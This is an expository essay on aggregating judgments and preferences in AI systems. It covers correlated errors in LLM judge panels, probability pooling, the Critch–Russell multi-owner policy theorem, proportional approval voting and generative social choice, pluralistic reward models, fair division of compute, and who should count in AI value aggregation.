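Developers often have several language models judge an answer and follow the majority. The jury theorem supports this only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if their errors were random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

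Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this costs a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates logically to another, and a judgment counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The sample deliberately included sentences that people read differently, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most annotators did not share.

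Adding more models does not solve the problem. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. In their simplest model, the error rate of a majority cannot fall below

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where p is the accuracy of each judge, ρ the correlation between the judges' underlying scores, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. They measured an average correlation of nearly 0.6 between open models from different families. For judges who are right 80% of the time, that means an error rate of at least 14%, however many vote. Sampling the same model repeatedly barely helped, since its answers were almost perfectly correlated.

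A panel can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* (2026) beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. In these comparisons, the best model was chosen after the scores were known, so a panel may still be a sensible precaution for someone who does not know which model to trust.

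Independent advisers would have a different drawback because users would see them disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, count a panel as visibly split if at least two advisers are on each side. As a panel of independent, competent but fallible advisers grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain. If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, the split approaches certainty faster than the correct majority does.

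The 80% threshold comes from comparing two probabilities. With K advisers of accuracy p, the chance that they are unanimous or nearly so shrinks roughly like pᴷ, and the chance of a wrong majority roughly like (2√(p(1 − p)))ᴷ. These shrink at the same rate when p = 4(1 − p), or p = 0.8. With six advisers of 60% accuracy, a split is already at least as likely as a correct majority. This first happens with 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and with 32 at 75%, and it never happens at 80% or above.

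A panel can therefore split and still be reliable. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet users would see a split about 61% of the time. They should still pay attention to the margin. If 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time split 8–6, the chance that the majority is right falls from 93.8% to 84.5%.

Shared errors can also hide disagreement. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges. Sasahara and colleagues limit their result to questions with a true answer. They warn that treating a contested value question as settled can hide legitimate disagreement from users.

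### Pooling probabilities

People are often unsure, and a yes-or-no vote leaves out how sure they are. Suppose Ana thinks a new drug is 90% likely to be safe and Ben thinks it is 50% likely. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of their probabilities for an event E:

P(E) = w₁P₁(E) + w₂P₂(E), where the weights add up to 1.

*Geometric pooling* multiplies their probabilities for each possible outcome s, using the weights as exponents, and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

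P(s) is proportional to P₁(s)^w₁ × P₂(s)^w₂.

With equal weights, linear pooling gives the drug a 70% chance of being safe. Geometric pooling takes √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67 for safe and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.22 for unsafe, then rescales them to sum to 1, which gives a 75% chance of being safe.

Now a test produces a result that is four times as likely if the drug is unsafe.

| | Ana | Ben | Linear | Geometric |
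|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 90% | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| Each person updates, then pool | 69% | 20% | 45% | 43% |
| Pool, then update | – | – | 37% | 43% |

Geometric pooling gives the same answer whether people update on shared evidence before or after pooling, but linear pooling can give different answers. Linear pooling can also make two events dependent when everyone agrees they are independent. Suppose Ana gives each of two independent events a 90% chance and Ben gives each 10%. With equal weights, linear pooling gives each event a 50% chance but both together 41%. Independence would require 25%, which is the result of geometric pooling over the four combinations of events.

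The result of geometric pooling, however, depends on how finely the group divides the possibilities. Suppose the group splits "unsafe" into mild and serious side effects. Ana gives these 9% and 1%, and Ben gives them 10% and 40%. Neither has changed their mind about how likely the drug is to be safe, but the pooled probability of safety rises from 75% to 81%. Linear pooling still gives 70%. Under geometric pooling, a person can also veto a possibility by giving it a probability of zero. A group that will keep learning has a good reason to pool geometrically if it can settle the list of possibilities in advance.

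Neither pooling method adds up separate evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben both start out 50% sure of safety, run separate trials and each end up 80% sure. Each trial favours safety by 4 to 1, so together they favour it by 16 to 1. Someone who saw both trials would be 94% sure, but both pooling methods give 80%. Ana and Ben would do better to share their results before anyone combines their opinions.

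### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Decisions usually depend on both beliefs and values, and combining people's beliefs and values together is harder than combining either alone. The two men who both want to fight a duel show why, and their case is awkward for the Pareto principle. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives each man a utility of 1 for winning, 0 for calling the duel off and −5 for losing. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting, so both prefer to fight. But one of them must lose, so their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins. Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*.

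Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people agree on the probabilities. Suppose instead that they differ enough in both their beliefs and their utilities, and that society, like each of its members, maximises expected utility. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, showed that society can then respect every unanimous preference only by copying one person's preferences.

The duel shows how the conflict arises. Harsanyi's theorem still covers gambles with agreed probabilities, so society's utility must be a weighted sum of the two men's utilities. With equal weights, the duel gives society a utility of −4 whoever wins, so society must reject it whatever it believes about the men's skill. Unequal weights do not help in general, because the men could face another duel whose stakes cancel the difference in weights. The conflict disappears only if one man has no weight.

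Gilboa and colleagues blame the Pareto principle, which they would apply only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. Under this *restricted Pareto condition*, if everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They prove that this holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities, which is linear pooling if no weight is negative. With equal weights, society gives each duellist a 50% chance of winning and opposes the duel. They conclude only that the men's agreement is no reason for society to favour the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

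Agreement about probabilities can also mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the restricted condition can require society to go against what everyone would prefer if they pooled their private information. Suppose the drug in Ana and Ben's trials is worth approving only if it is more than 90% likely to be safe. Each is 80% sure that it is safe, so both would reject it. Because their probabilities match, the condition requires society to reject it too. If they had shared their results, both would have been 94% sure and approved it.

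Another proposal, from Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014), is to count a unanimous preference only if some single belief would make it reasonable for everyone. The duel fails this test because each duellist needs more than a 5/6 chance of winning for the fight to be worthwhile, and no single belief gives both of them that. A swap between someone who likes apples and someone who likes pears passes, because it depends on a difference in tastes, and tastes cannot be wrong.

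### A machine that settles its owners' bets

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, asked what a machine should do if its owners disagree about the facts and want a policy that is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

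If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. But it could give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy before they see the cake. A robot that always maximised the same weighted sum of their utilities could not give both an expected 27. It would split the cake if both weights were between a third and two thirds, and otherwise give all of it to the same person whatever the colour.

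The main theorem describes every policy that is Pareto-optimal in this sense. At each step, the machine must maximise

w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂[U₂].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁(observations) is the probability Alice originally assigned to what the machine has since observed, and E₁[U₁] is her expected utility under her updated beliefs. Bob's terms are defined the same way. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 90% and she gets the whole cake.

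The weights shift because each possible future counts toward an expected utility in proportion to its probability. Bob thought the cake was unlikely to be red, so he expected to lose little by agreeing to get nothing if it was. If the owners have the same beliefs, their weights never change, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

Over time, even a small difference in accuracy can leave one person with almost no influence. Suppose the machine observes a series of independent events. Alice gives each a 60% chance and Bob 50%, and 60% of them happen. If they start with equal weights, Bob has 12% of the total weight after 100 events and about 1/24,000 after 500.

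The argument for accepting this is that both owners chose the policy and expected to gain from it. Critch and Russell add that people, companies or countries may refuse to share an AI system if they all prefer another available policy. Two countries that could not agree on a joint system might race to build their own, leaving less time to make them safe.

But Alice and Bob, like the duellists, agree only because their beliefs differ. Each needs more than a two-thirds chance of winning to expect more than 20 from the bet, and no single belief about the colour gives both of them that chance. The bet produces a total utility of 30, against 40 for splitting the cake. By the standard of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, their unanimous preference for the bet does not count.

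The theorem also assumes that the owners know one another's beliefs when they create the machine, and still disagree. Two companies with good advisers might come close to that, and could reasonably hold each other to the result, but millions of users would not come close. Children would inherit the results of bets they never made, and many users would lose influence because they had worse schools or newspapers, even though being wrong about the world does not make their interests matter less.

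A developer could instead let people's track records affect only the robot's predictions and keep the weights on their interests fixed. The robot would then split the cake. But beforehand, Alice and Bob would each expect more from the bet, so it would be harder to persuade them to accept this fairer policy.

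## Proportional outputs and fair shares

Unlike a presidency, the output of many collective choices can be divided, as Alice and Bob's robot could split the cake. A council has many seats, a list of suggested answers has room for several, and an assistant that gets the same question thousands of times can vary its reply. The problem is then how much of the output each part of the group should get.

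### Filling five places

Suppose an assistant shows its users a list of five suggested answers. Of 100 users, 60 approve the same five answers, and the other 40 all approve a different five. Under plain approval voting, the majority's answers get 60 approvals each and fill the whole list.

*Proportional approval voting* gives less weight to each further success. A user who approves j of the answers on a list adds

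1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/j

to that list's score, and the list with the highest total wins.

| Majority's answers | Minority's answers | Score from the 60 | Score from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 137 | 0 | 137 |
| 4 | 1 | 125 | 40 | 165 |
| 3 | 2 | 110 | 60 | 170 |
| 2 | 3 | 90 | 73.3 | 163.3 |

Each further answer for a group adds the group's size divided by the number of answers the group would then have. That is 60, 30, 20 and 15 for the majority's first four answers, and 40, 20 and 13.3 for the minority's first three. The five largest of these numbers are 60, 40, 30, 20 and 20, so the majority gets three places and the minority two. Many parliaments use this calculation, known as the D'Hondt method, to allocate seats to parties. Aziz (2018), in *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond*, notes that a one-at-a-time version of the rule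 matches D'Hondt when voters fall into separate blocs.

If every success counted in full instead, the majority would again take every place. If only a user's first success counted, every list with at least one answer from each side would score 100, so the minority could get four places. *Allocation Proportionality of OWA–Based Committee Scoring Rules* (2026) describes a version for ranked ballots that applies the same harmonic weights to Borda scores.

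Real voters rarely form separate blocs, so proportionality needs a more general definition. In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) start from the idea that with n voters and k places, n/k voters are enough to claim one place. *Justified representation* requires that if a group of at least that size all approve the same alternative, at least one of them approves something on the list. The condition also applies to subgroups, so it can require more than one satisfied member. If 20 of the 40 minority users approved nothing on the list, for example, those 20 would themselves be large enough to claim a place.

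Plain approval voting fails this test in the example because none of the 40 approves any of the winning answers. But the test is weak, since a list with four of the minority's answers and one of the majority's would pass. *Extended justified representation* is stricter. If a group is large enough for ℓ places and its members agree on at least ℓ alternatives, at least one member must approve ℓ or more of the winners. In the example, only the three-to-two split meets this requirement. Aziz and colleagues prove that proportional approval voting always meets it, and that it is the only rule that does so among those that give fixed weights to successive approvals.

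Finding the best list under this rule is NP-hard. A common shortcut adds one answer at a time, but it can fail even the weaker test. The *method of equal shares*, which Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced in 2020, is both fast and proportional in the stricter sense. It gives each of the 100 users a twentieth of a place to contribute, and adding an answer takes one full place. The 60 can add three answers, and the 40 can add two. When supporters overlap, the method picks the answer that can be added with the smallest maximum contribution from any one supporter. It may leave places empty if no remaining answer's supporters have enough left to add it.

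All these rules treat every additional approved answer as a benefit. If the majority's five answers are five wordings of one reply, that reply gets three places and the majority gains nothing from the second and third. A developer would have to remove near-copies before applying the rules.

### Having a language model write the list

Voters can only approve what is on the ballot, and a statement that many would endorse may not be there. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write new statements and to predict how each participant would rate them, based on what participants have written about the topic. With n participants and k statements to choose, the procedure runs as follows:

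1. The model writes a statement that as many as n/k of the remaining participants would rate as highly as possible. More exactly, it maximises the rating of the last person in that group, the (n/k)th most favourable.
2. The model predicts every remaining participant's rating, and the procedure assigns the statement to the n/k people who would rate it highest.
3. Those people leave the pool, and the procedure starts again until there are k statements.

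If the model writes and predicts perfectly, the result satisfies *balanced justified representation*. This means that each statement represents an equal number of people, up to rounding, and no group of n/k or more people has a shared complaint. A group has a shared complaint if its members would all rate the same other statement at or above a certain level, but all rate their assigned statements below that level.

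To prove this, suppose a group has such a complaint, and consider its first member to leave the pool. The whole group was in the pool until then, so the model could have written the statement they all wanted. The statement it wrote instead had n/k supporters at that level or higher, including the member who left, so that member has no complaint after all. The argument covers every statement anyone could write, whereas guarantees for ordinary elections cover only the listed candidates.

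A real model does neither job perfectly. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 US residents' opinions about abortion. Its predictions of ratings it hadn't seen were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and it put pairs of different ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. GPT-4o was bad at finding people who might agree with one another, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm for that and had the model write statements for the resulting groups.

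In a pilot in August 2024, the procedure turned those 100 people's opinions into five statements. Three supported abortion rights and one opposed abortion. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each statement.

| | Procedure | GPT-4o asked directly for five statements |
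|---|---|---|
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| "Excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 | 78 |
| Less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group found with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

Both lists did well, partly because the researchers chose the matching that maximised the ratings. The largest groups with a complaint were also far below the 20 people needed to break the guarantee, though the researchers could check each list only against the statements on the other. The evidence that the procedure improves on asking the model directly is thin, since it rests on six people out of 100 on one topic. The procedure's stronger advantage is that people can check it. Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements as well, and adopting the list only if none of those statements reveals a large enough group with a complaint.

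Scale is also a difficulty because a model can read only a limited amount at once. With 1,000 participants and five statements, a model that reads at most 160 people's opinions at a time cannot support the guarantee for every possible pattern of opinion, however many times it is queried. If opinions have enough structure, random samples are sufficient. The required sample size does not depend on the number of participants, but it grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of statements.

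A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. If 80 people share 160 words, each controls two words, and a 40-word statement needs 20 backers. Opinions therefore get space in proportion to their support. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a list with one equally long statement for each view would be misleading.

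If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β levels and written statements can fall short by up to δ levels, members of a large group may end up as much as 2β + δ levels below the level guaranteed without errors. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller shortfall. On a six-level scale, a one-level prediction error alone can leave them two levels short.

They tested the new version on three sets of drug reviews and a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, using GPT-4o to estimate how users would rate the lists on a scale from 1 to 6. The new version's average ratings ranged from 3.39 to 3.87, compared with 2.75 to 3.10 when GPT-4o wrote the whole list at once. On reviews of an obesity drug, the new version's lead over two of the four simpler methods could have been due to chance. But Boehmer and colleagues used different prompts for building the lists and for the final scoring, and the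 two prompts' estimates agreed only weakly, so at least one prompt must estimate people's opinions poorly.

### Proportional training

An assistant usually gives one reply at a time, but its replies can be proportional over many conversations. Random dictatorship would achieve this for the original 100 users by giving each reply in proportion to the number of users who rank it first. Ordinary reward fitting and Nash learning would both favour the compromise reply, which sets out both sides.

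Pairwise comparisons are not enough to determine those first choices. Of the 100 users, 40 prefer the verdict (A) to presenting both sides (B), 40 prefer A to declining (C), and 65 prefer B to C. A different electorate, in which only 5 of 100 people rank A first, would produce the same figures: 5 people with the ranking A, B, C; 35 with B, A, C; 25 with B, C, A; and 35 with C, A, B.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* uses pairwise comparisons to set an upper limit on the share of people who like each reply best. Everyone whose favourite is reply A prefers it to every other reply, so that share can't be larger than the smallest share of people who prefer A in any comparison. The proposed method gives each reply a probability proportional to its limit.

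| Reply | True first choices | Worst result in any comparison | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verdict | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| B: both sides | 25% | 60% | 44% |
| C: decline | 35% | 35% | 26% |

Each group's favourite appears at least 74% as often as the group's size would justify, although the developer never saw a full ranking. The guarantee gets weaker as replies are added. With M replies, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in every electorate. For a shortlist of 20, that limit is 10%.

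Proportionality also conflicts with Condorcet's principle. A rule that always gives the Condorcet winner would give B every time here, leaving 75 users without their favourite. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* lets the developer choose a compromise between the two by multiplying each reply's weight by e^(βu), where u is the reply's worst result. With β = 10, B's probability rises to 88%.

In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional method's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for reward fitting and 77% for Nash learning. But it gave every group at least 49% of its share, whereas the other two methods left at least one group with nothing. The results were weaker for a small language model. On questions about favourite colours, with invented raters, the worst-served group got only 9% of its share.

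In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several weighted reward models instead of one. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two answers, the combined weight of the models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer the first answer, for example, models with 60% of the weight should score it higher. A single reward model that scores it higher is off by 40 percentage points.

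The number of reward models can be small, because a number proportional to 1/ε is enough to bring the average squared error down to ε, however many people there are. In practice, the researchers trained the models one after another, each on the disagreement that the earlier ones had not captured. On four datasets, one of which used scores from models instead of human raters, two to four reward models together matched the split of opinion better than any single one could. Improvement levelled off at about six models.

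Matching every pairwise result does not guarantee proportional replies, though. The two electorates above have identical pairwise results, so in a perfectly calibrated set of reward models, those that rank the verdict first could carry 40% of the weight or 5%. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot distinguish these cases, and that developers would have to ask people for rankings or for their favourite from a larger set.

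A more direct approach is to train a separate model for each community and weight the models by population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this assumes each model represents its community well, which is a strong assumption and hard to test.

### When separate answers are the wrong output

Some decisions allow only one answer. A country can publish five statements about abortion, but it needs one law. An assistant either has a rule about reporting threats of violence to the police or it doesn't, and users who plan around that rule need to know which. A list of representative statements can inform such a decision, but somebody still has to make it using a rule that picks a single winner.

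Random variation is also unacceptable if some of the answers are dangerous. If 10% of raters wanted the assistant to explain how to make a poison, a proportional model would explain it in 10% of conversations. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can drop the reward models that disagree unusually often with the population and lose little calibration. This removes extreme views, but it could also remove a harmless minority's views, because the test measures unpopularity rather than harm. They think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than a proportional answer on highly contested questions.

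*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes a different objection, that users see only the replies to what they themselves have said, never the overall spread of answers. Suppose two assistants are equally proportional, in that their replies match the 100 users' first choices overall. The first picks each reply at random in those proportions, so most users often get a reply they didn't want. The second works out what each user wants and supplies it, so no user ever sees the other side's view.

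Critics of personalisation worry about the second assistant. In their survey of alignment and social choice, Halpern and colleagues warn that adapting to each user can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. The paper on calibrated rewards gives this as one reason for keeping the number of reward models small. Neither work measures the effect, so how much separate answers would divide people is still unknown. The worry seems serious for politics but minor for recipes or short stories, where variety is useful and one person's answer hardly affects anyone else.

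### Dividing time and money

People who share an assistant may also have to share the computers that run it. Suppose 60 researchers need a cluster set up in one way and 40 need it set up in another, and each researcher's utility is the share of time the cluster spends in their preferred setup. If the first setup gets a share x, the sum of utilities is greatest at x = 1, so the majority gets all the time. The minimum is greatest at x = ½. *Maximum Nash welfare* chooses the division with the highest product of everyone's utilities,

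x⁶⁰ × (1 − x)⁴⁰,

which is greatest at x = 0.6. This is Nash's bargaining product with the disagreement point at zero, and here it gives each group time in proportion to its size. Proportional approval voting is a close relative. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j grows roughly like the logarithm of j, and maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising a product.

Shares can also be private. Suppose Ana and Ben divide three blocks of time on the cluster, and each block can go to only one of them.

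| | Morning | Afternoon | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ana | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Value to Ben | 5 | 1 | 4 |

A division is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have another person's share. Giving Ana the morning and Ben the rest meets this standard, because Ana values the morning at 6 and Ben's blocks at 4, while Ben values both shares at 5. The standard assumes that people are equally entitled. It requires no comparison between Ana's numbers and Ben's, since each person compares the shares by their own preferences.

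Envy-freeness is sometimes impossible, as when two people want one block. A weaker standard, *envy-freeness up to one item*, allows Ben to envy Ana if removing one item from her share would end his envy. If each person values a share at the sum of the values of its items, people can always meet this standard by taking turns to pick.

Maximum Nash welfare gives Ana the morning and afternoon and Ben the night, because 9 × 4 = 36 is more than 6 × 5 = 30. Ben now envies Ana, since her share is worth 6 to him and his own is worth 4. Without the morning, her share would be worth only 1 to him, so the division is still envy-free up to one item. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2016 that maximum Nash welfare always has this property when the value of a share is the sum of the values of its items, and that no other division is better for one person without being worse for someone else.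 A drawback of maximizing the product is that it rejects the 6 × 5 division here, in which neither person would have envied the other.

In 2011, Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed a related rule for computing clusters, *dominant resource fairness*, which equalises people's shares of whichever resource each uses most heavily. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ana's jobs needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of Ben's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. Under the rule, Ana runs three jobs and uses two thirds of the memory, and Ben runs two and uses two thirds of the processors. Neither could run as many jobs with the other's processors and memory.

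Dividing a bill is different because what matters is who caused the cost. Ana, Ben and Cleo use a computing service at different times of day, so they can share one machine large enough for whoever needs the most capacity. Separate machines would cost $30, $60 and $90 a day respectively, so the shared machine costs $90. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced a way to divide such a cost in 1953, now called the *Shapley value*. Each user's share is the cost they add when the users join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

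| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Cleo adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Ana, Cleo, Ben | $30 | $0 | $60 |
| Ben, Ana, Cleo | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| Ben, Cleo, Ana | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| Cleo, Ana, Ben | $0 | $0 | $90 |
| Cleo, Ben, Ana | $0 | $0 | $90 |
| Average | $10 | $25 | $55 |

The averages come out this way because all three users need the first $30 of capacity, so they split it three ways. Ben and Cleo split the next $30, and Cleo alone pays the last $30. If they had divided the bill equally, Ana would have gained nothing from sharing, because she would have paid the same $30 as on her own.

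Shapley proved that this is the only division that covers the whole cost, charges users equally if they always add the same amount, charges nothing to anyone who never adds to the cost, and charges each user the same total whether two bills are divided separately or together. It bases fairness only on responsibility for costs, so it charges a hospital and a hobbyist the same for the same use. The same formula can divide credit. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed using it to value training data by how much each example adds to a model's accuracy. With many users or examples, there are too many orders to list, so people estimate the average from a random sample.

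The result also depends on who counts as one user. If Ana's team held two accounts, each with the same needs as before, four users would split the first $30, and her team would pay $15 instead of $10 for the same machine.

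## Who is counted, with what weight, and on which decisions

All these rules start from a list of people, and the choice of list can matter more than the choice of rule. With the original 100 users, the verdict won under plurality rule, declining won under a runoff, and setting out both sides won under the Borda count. Suppose the developer also asks 60 people who don't use the assistant but are often discussed in its answers, and they all rank declining first, both sides second and the verdict last. Declining now has 95 first choices out of 160 and wins under all three rules. The remaining question is whether the developer should have asked those 60 people.

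### The boundary problem

A group can't settle who may vote by voting, because it would first need to know who may vote on that question. Philosophers call this the *boundary problem*. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller (2020) points out that handing the choice to a second democratic body risks an infinite regress, since somebody must decide who belongs to that body.

Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, describes three main answers:

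- The *affinity principle* gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent is probably its registered users.
- The *all-subjected principle* gives a say to everyone whom the decision binds, such as employees whose company makes them follow the assistant's instructions.
- The *all-affected principle* gives a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects, which could include the 60 people whom the answers discuss.

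Membership is the easiest test to apply, but earlier choices affect who is a member. A list of registered users, for example, depends on where the company offers the assistant and what it charges.

The case for the all-subjected principle is that a body that can force people to obey may dominate them, and a vote gives them some protection. But the principle offers little guidance about bodies that don't issue orders. Miller gives the example of a residents' association that plants trees and repaints buildings. It coerces nobody, yet a resident should surely have a say.

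### Why "everyone affected" may mean everyone

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle gives almost everybody a vote on almost everything. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Suppose one option would affect only Ana and the other only Ben. If only people whom the actual decision affects may vote, nobody knows who the voters are until the vote is over.
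2. The electorate must therefore include everyone whom any possible option could affect.
3. A dollar or an hour spent on one purpose could go to any other, so the possible options affect practically everyone.

Goodin concluded that in principle everyone should have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world", although he admitted that real institutions could only approximate this.

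The all-subjected principle may not be much narrower. Goodin's later *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) notes that states claim the right to prosecute people anywhere in the world who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism. Miller answers that such laws hardly shape most foreigners' lives, and that states should stop making such far-reaching laws where self-defence doesn't require them. Similarly, a developer can limit whom a rule applies to instead of giving more people a vote on it.

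Lagerspetz thinks that Goodin's reading of the all-affected principle is the only coherent one, and that it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries. If a worldwide vote is impractical, we can't use the principle to decide whether a national or a local vote is the next best thing.

Including too many people can also do harm. Suppose a decision affects 1,000 people, and a million others may vote on it too. Goodin expected the million to vote at random and their votes to cancel out. Lagerspetz objects that people with nothing at stake often vote from prejudice or by mistake. If just 50.1% of the million vote one way, their margin of 2,000 votes outweighs even a unanimous 1,000. Even if the million all tossed coins, they would still outvote a unanimous 1,000 about 16% of the time.

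Another reply is that being affected doesn't entitle anyone to a vote. Valentini cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of rejected suitors, who have a great deal at stake in a person's choice of spouse but no right to take part in it. Miller argues that affected people can usually demand due consideration of their interests rather than a vote. This seems right for many of the people affected by an assistant's answers, but it protects them less well than a vote would, because the developer decides what consideration is due.

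Under the scheme in Goodin's 2024 chapter, the expansion would be less alarming than it sounds. Local voters would still decide local matters, a higher tier would handle only matters that cross borders, and no tier could intrude on a protected private sphere.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

A group can give people different amounts of influence rather than only including or excluding them. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". This principle covers both inclusion and weighting, since people with no stake get no power. They point out that every election already uses unequal weights, since citizens get one vote and outsiders get zero.

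Their theorem uses a separate weight for each pair of options. If I(x) measures how well option x serves a person's interests, that person's weight in a vote between x and y is

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|,

where f can be chosen to give extra priority to the worst-off. If people vote for whatever serves their interests better, the weighted majority always favours the option with the higher sum of f(I). Suppose f leaves the numbers unchanged, and three people have these interests in the assistant's replies:

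| | A: verdict | B: both sides | C: decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cleo | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 6 |

With one vote each, the three produce Condorcet's cycle. Weighting removes it.

| Contest | One vote each | Weighted by stakes |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A, 2 to 1 | A, 4 to 2 |
| B against C | B, 2 to 1 | B, 6 to 4 |
| C against A | C, 2 to 1 | A, 6 to 2 |

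Ben and Cleo outvote Ana in the last contest, although they each have 1 unit at stake and she has 6. Each weighted margin is the difference between two totals, so the weighted results can't form a cycle.

Anyone who knew the table could add up the columns without a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that voting is still needed because people often know roughly how much others have at stake without knowing which side they are on. A planner can see that a dam matters most to the families living beside the river without knowing whether they want it.

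Measuring stakes is the harder problem. The weights require interpersonal comparisons, and they change from one contest to another. Ana's weight is 1 in one contest and 6 in another, so a shortlist of 20 replies would need 190 sets of weights, one for each pair. Asking people how much they have at stake invites them to exaggerate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes by a theory of justice that compares how well people's lives go, and they don't give extra votes to people who merely feel strongly. But people who disagree about justice will also disagree about the weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey present the principle as a general guide, not an exact formula.

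Goodin's chapter offers a defence of equal votes. If representatives decide a wide range of matters, and each person has more at stake in some and less in others, these differences may roughly balance out. That could justify equal votes on the general policies of an assistant that millions of people use for all kinds of tasks, but not on those of a system that only advises people with one rare disease, because the patients have far more at stake than anyone else.

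### What a developer has to settle first

Some proposals would have an AI learn society's values and act on them, so that its designers don't have to impose their own. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, objects that society has no single set of values for the AI to find. Somebody must first settle *standing* (whose values count), *measurement* (how to find out what they are) and *aggregation* (how to combine them). The AI can't settle these by consulting society, because the answers depend on whom it consults and how. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

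The way people's values are measured can by itself change the result. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her stated views on how she ought to drive would save energy.

The hard cases about standing involve those who can't speak for themselves, or who might speak too often:

- Future people could vastly outnumber everyone alive, but nobody can survey them. Somebody living now has to act as their proxy.
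- Robots already manage livestock in some places. If they learn values only from humans, they may perpetuate the animals' suffering, but counting the animals' interests might reduce the supply of food.
- An advanced AI might deserve standing, and it can be copied. With one vote per copy, 1,000 copies would outvote 100 human users by ten to one. Baum compares excluding AIs merely to avoid losing to them with apartheid in South Africa.

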